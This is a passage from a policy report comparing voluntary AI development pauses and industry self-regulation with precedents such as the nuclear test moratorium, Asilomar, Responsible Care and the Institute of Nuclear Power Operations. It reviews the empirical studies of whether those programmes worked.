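| Fission papers, 1939–40 | A few research teams | Low, but enormous military stakes | High, because the breach was a publication | None | None until wartime secrecy |
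| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | Low at first | Low until publication | An international conference | Possible loss of funding, and NIH rules from 1976 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | Low, but enormous military stakes | High in the atmosphere, low for small underground tests | One year, then two months more, then none | Public opinion and the threat of renewed testing |
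| H5N1, 2012–13 | 39 researchers | Low | Low until publication | 60 days, then a review of safety rules | Funders and national regulators |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Low at first, now growing | Low until someone announces a birth | Safety and broad consensus, with nobody to judge either | National laws, stricter after 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | The few laboratories that might develop the ability | Low for the organisms, higher for the molecules | Low | Compelling evidence of safety | Loss of US federal funding since 2026 |
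| AI pauses, 2026 | Two companies, acting separately | Very high | Low without inside access | Set by each company, if at all | Some liability for false statements |

These cases can't show how often voluntary restraint works. People remember Asilomar because scientists stopped, and He Jiankui because his breach was so shocking. Nobody keeps a list of the calls for restraint that researchers ignored, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. The sample may also leave out successes, since scientists who quietly decide against an experiment rarely attract attention.

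McDonnell tried to reduce this problem by including a failure. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory, and the Soviets rejected it within two weeks. McDonnell compared this failure with the test moratorium and a successful agreement on nuclear sharing, and concluded that rivals cooperate more easily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, both are thinking about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. But three cases are too few to test three conditions, and six cases are too few to test the five conditions in the table.

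These cases can disprove some sweeping claims. Hostile governments stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty, so rivals can restrain themselves without being forced to. Nearly every expert opposed He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies, so agreement among experts isn't enough to ensure restraint.

The earlier moratoria also suggest that pauses work better when they are short and tied to a specific task. The geneticists had a conference to hold, and the flu researchers had safety rules for governments to review. The nuclear powers had a treaty to negotiate, and their moratorium became much more fragile once they stopped believing they could reach one. Anthropic's six-week delay also has a task, but the company hasn't published its criteria for completing it.

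### How AI development compares

Like the geneticists of 1974, AI developers have warned about their own work and want a say in the rules. But they have no equivalent of NIH, which made its safety rules a condition of funding. Their money comes from investors and customers, most of whom want better models soon. An essential supplier, such as a maker of advanced chips, could in principle attach safety conditions to its sales, but it would lose revenue by doing so.

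The H5N1 pause is the closest precedent for a company that delays its own work and decides when to resume. Flu researchers also faced competition, since a scientist who publishes second gets less credit. They lost about a year of work on the paused experiments, but they kept their jobs and could study other things. An AI company that stopped training for a year could lose its place at the frontier and much of its value.

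A pause in frontier AI would need far fewer participants than one in human genome editing. He Jiankui needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment to edit human embryos, so thousands of people could have done the same. Only a few companies can currently afford to train a frontier model, at least until cheaper methods let others catch up. But dangerous AI systems would be harder to give up than mirror bacteria, because they are often the same models that make money, whereas biologists can develop drugs from mirror-image molecules without making the bacteria.

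The nuclear test moratorium has the most in common with a joint slowdown by AI companies or by the United States and China. It involved a few powerful rivals who distrusted each other, disagreed about inspections, and feared falling behind. But on McDonnell's three conditions, AI in 2026 looks more like 1961 than 1958. Leaders in Washington and Beijing each suspect that a slowdown would help the other side, many people expect decisive advances within a few years, and outsiders still can't confirm most pauses.

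If governments can't solve the verification problem, they might respond as they did in the 1963 test ban treaty. Large training runs are relatively easy to detect, like atmospheric tests, while research on better algorithms is easy to hide, like small underground tests. Governments might therefore ban only the largest runs, as Karnofsky feared, and companies could continue their research, much as the superpowers kept improving their weapons through underground tests.

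## Voluntary self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Chemical and nuclear power companies have more in common with AI developers than flu researchers or governments do, because they make money from a dangerous technology. Both industries have promised to operate more safely than the law requires. Members of the chemical industry's programme reduced their toxic pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly. The nuclear industry's programme seems to have worked much better, but an insurer and a powerful regulator backed it.

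### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade association that later became the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

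The programme had six codes with more than 100 practices on subjects such as preventing pollution, planning for emergencies and protecting workers. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes set standards for procedures rather than results. For example, one code called for ongoing reductions in waste but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

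Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far the association could punish members, a problem AI developers would share.

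Some economists would expect such a programme to fail because poor performers are especially keen to join, since they gain the most from the group's good name (adverse selection), and because a company makes less effort once membership protects its reputation (moral hazard). Other scholars think a programme can work without penalties, because executives shame one another, adopt new values, and share methods that save money.

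Adverse selection also makes it hard to measure whether a programme works. Suppose a dirty company emits 200 tonnes of a chemical a year, a clean one emits 100, and only the dirty one joins. If the programme cuts the dirty company's emissions by 20%, that company still emits 160 tonnes. Comparing the two companies would suggest that membership makes companies dirtier, even though the programme reduced emissions.

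### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that American plants must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members owned roughly a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox gave each one a weight, *w*. The weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds a company could spill before it had to report an emergency. A plant's weighted total was Σ *w* × *e*, where *e* is the number of pounds of each chemical it emitted. A pound of arsenic, with a limit of one pound, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, with a limit of 5,000 pounds.

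They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. This kept large plants from scoring worse just because of their size.

The companies that joined at the start tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others of their size and type. This fits adverse selection, although well-known companies also had a good reason to protect the industry's reputation. King and Lenox found no sign that heavy polluters rushed to join later.

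Members then improved more slowly than non-members. To check whether this was because different kinds of companies had joined, King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company or plant with itself over time. In this model the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

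The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme helped by spurring non-members to improve, which would make it look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

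King and Lenox also acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. And emissions reflect only part of what the six codes covered.

### Correcting for who joined

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and tried to solve the selection problem with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable makes a company more likely to join but affects a particular plant's pollution only through membership.

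An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea using Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might give Dow a reason to join Responsible Care. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, for a reason unrelated to how clean that plant is. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a better idea of what membership itself does. This doesn't work for companies with only one plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

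"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" found that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out three to four years of progress. Moral hazard could explain the increase, as companies may have used membership as a substitute for cleaning up.

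The size of this effect is uncertain. In the earlier version, which used fewer plants, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The method also assumes that improvements don't spread between a company's plants. If Dow solved a pollution problem at a plant in New Jersey and used the same solution at one in Louisiana, the comparison would be misleading. However, neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

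### Why accidents may have fallen

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for which companies joined, they estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, and that it reduced their accidents by about 69%.

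That reduction looks too large. It implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have been nearly four times as dangerous as non-members' plants. The estimate is based on only 304 accidents and is barely statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched similar plants, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Both methods still suggest the programme reduced accidents.

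They explain the contrast with pollution by what companies had to do to keep each promise. Preventing accidents benefits a company because accidents lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent them by paying closer attention, and workers have every reason to cooperate. To cut pollution, a company usually has to buy new equipment, and it may gain nothing if the law doesn't restrict the chemical. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed laggards to follow the codes, and this pressure probably worked better when the laggards would benefit too.

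AI developers have a similar mixture of incentives. Securing model weights benefits the company, as preventing accidents does, while a long pause is more like cutting pollution. Peer pressure among AI companies is therefore more likely to improve their security than to make them stop training.

### What outside certification added

The trade association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. It responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association also made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

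Later studies give little support for such optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

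One likely reason is that auditors were checking whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, which Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft of their study doesn't require any particular level of emissions. Members may also have had less left to improve, because by 2002 laws covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988.

Certification of AI developers could have the same weakness if auditors checked only whether each company followed its own safety framework.

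### Voluntary environmental programmes in general

Studies of other voluntary environmental programmes have produced conflicting results. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, found that, overall, participants improved no more than non-participants.

A meta-analysis can't correct flaws in the studies it combines, such as a failure to account properly for which companies join. An average can also hide differences between programmes. Vidovic and colleagues note that some researchers credit the 33/50 Program, an American scheme for reducing toxic chemicals that ended in 1995, with reductions, while others find none. Much of the American evidence dates from the 1990s.

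The best results come from ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that relies on outside audits. Vidovic and colleagues regard two studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, as the most systematic, and both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified plants. But Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and apparently got no benefit, so outside audits don't guarantee success.

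### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, after a presidential commission recommended such a body. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

INPO sets standards that often go beyond legal requirements, and it inspects plants against them. By 2011 its inspectors were visiting each of 66 sites every two years for five or six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The teams include engineers on loan from other nuclear companies, who contribute recent experience and take home ideas. More than 600 people helped in this way in 2006, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

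After an inspection, INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. It shares the grades with the heads of other companies but not with the public. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that chief executives have to attend when their peers discuss the evaluations. One executive told Claims Journal that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately". INPO also honours the best plants at an annual conference.

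If a company ignores INPO's criticism, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company. By 2007 it had never needed to, but a suspended company would have had trouble getting insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns collectively, reads INPO's reports and considers whether anything in them affects a plant's insurability. James Ellis, who ran INPO, listed insurance rates among the ways INPO holds members to account.

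The strongest threat comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees nuclear plants. INPO keeps its distance from the NRC so that companies will speak frankly to INPO's inspectors. But King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a plant to shut down.

### How much credit INPO deserves

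INPO's own figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the best-known study of this change, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after well over 100 interviews. The title refers to the industry's discovery that a serious accident at one company's plant could ruin all the other companies. Rees considered INPO highly successful. Later assessments have drawn on his work, including the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, which uses his categories, such as management involvement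 and learning from experience, to sort the lessons of Three Mile Island.

But every American operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare its members with similar companies outside it. The NRC also changed its safety policies after the accident. Interviews can show how INPO put pressure on managers, but they can't establish how much of the improvement would have happened without it. The evidence for INPO's success is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

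Rees thought conditions had favoured INPO. King and Lenox list three of the differences he noted between the nuclear and chemical industries: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, government regulation reduced competition between them, and the NRC acted as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Better operation was also profitable. A 1,000-megawatt plant that goes from 63% to 91% of its maximum output generates about 2.5 billion more kilowatt-hours of electricity a year.

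After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and caused a huge oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a body similar to INPO. It saw some of the same conditions in the oil industry as in nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that the whole industry's reputation depends on "its lowest-performing members". Oil companies also need the government's permission to operate.

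The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill did not want the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, to run the new body. The institute already wrote safety standards, many of which the government adopted as regulations. But people in the industry told the commission that these standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could easily meet. The institute had also resisted stricter government rules for years.

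The commission's staff wanted the new body to carry out independent audits and to be able to reward and punish companies. Some commissioners thought the government might have to make membership compulsory for companies that drilled in risky areas, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010). Co-chairman Bill Reilly said any such body should supplement strong federal regulation.

### How AI developers' arrangements compare

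King identifies three features of effective self-regulation. Outsiders, such as a government or campaign group, can pressure companies that don't comply. An impartial party checks compliance against clear standards. Members have a forum where they can revise the rules. Rees's work suggests three more features: a small number of companies, limited competition, and rules that also help the companies make money.

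| Feature | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | About 160 of some 1,500 companies | Every American operator | Leading American developers, through overlapping promises |
| Standards | Shared procedures, but each company set its own targets | Shared and demanding | Mostly each company's own policy |
| Inspection | Annual self-assessment | Inspections every two years by INPO and engineers from other companies | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, mostly shorter reviews elsewhere |
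| Peer pressure | Meetings between executives | Grades that other chief executives see | Public statements and competition for staff |
| Outside sanction | Almost none | Loss of insurance, or a shutdown order from the NRC | Small fines and lawsuits over false statements |
| Competition | Strong | Limited by regulation | Very strong |
| Effect on profit | Safety often paid, but cutting pollution often didn't | Better operation raised output | Security often pays, but a long pause doesn't |

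Like INPO's members, AI developers are few. Adverse selection also seems to be a smaller problem for them than it was for chemical companies. In a study of the White House commitments, the early signatories mostly scored better than the later ones, though the study included no companies that hadn't signed.

AI developers lack common standards and an inspector that visits all of them. The funding of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) offers a partial model. Each member pays dues based on its number of plants and reactors, so no company hires its own inspectors. An equivalent body for AI could charge developers based on the computing power they use for training. The developers would still jointly control its budget, and INPO has a similar weakness because its board is made up of utility executives.

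AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO's practice of using engineers from other nuclear companies as inspectors. Nuclear companies have little to lose by showing one another how they maintain a pump, whereas an engineer from OpenAI might learn valuable secrets at Anthropic. Independent evaluators such as METR would be a safer choice. However, competition doesn't always end cooperation. INPO reported in 2007 that nuclear companies had continued to share safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors.

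The industries also differ in how much one company's failure harms the rest. Three Mile Island helped prevent the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed AI developers, but OpenAI released Astra less than two months later. Unless the public or the government punishes the whole industry for one company's mistakes, a developer has less reason to care how safe its rivals are.

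No AI body is backed by a regulator like the NRC. Amodei's proposed law would provide that backing by letting the government block unsafe models. Insurers could apply some pressure sooner, for example by refusing to cover a developer that wouldn't let evaluators in. But a developer that can raise billions from investors might go without insurance, and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes.

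Even if AI developers created an effective equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), it might not lead them to pause. INPO helps companies run their plants better, and most of what it asks for also lets them sell more electricity. It has never had to persuade a company to delay a more powerful reactor while competitors built theirs.
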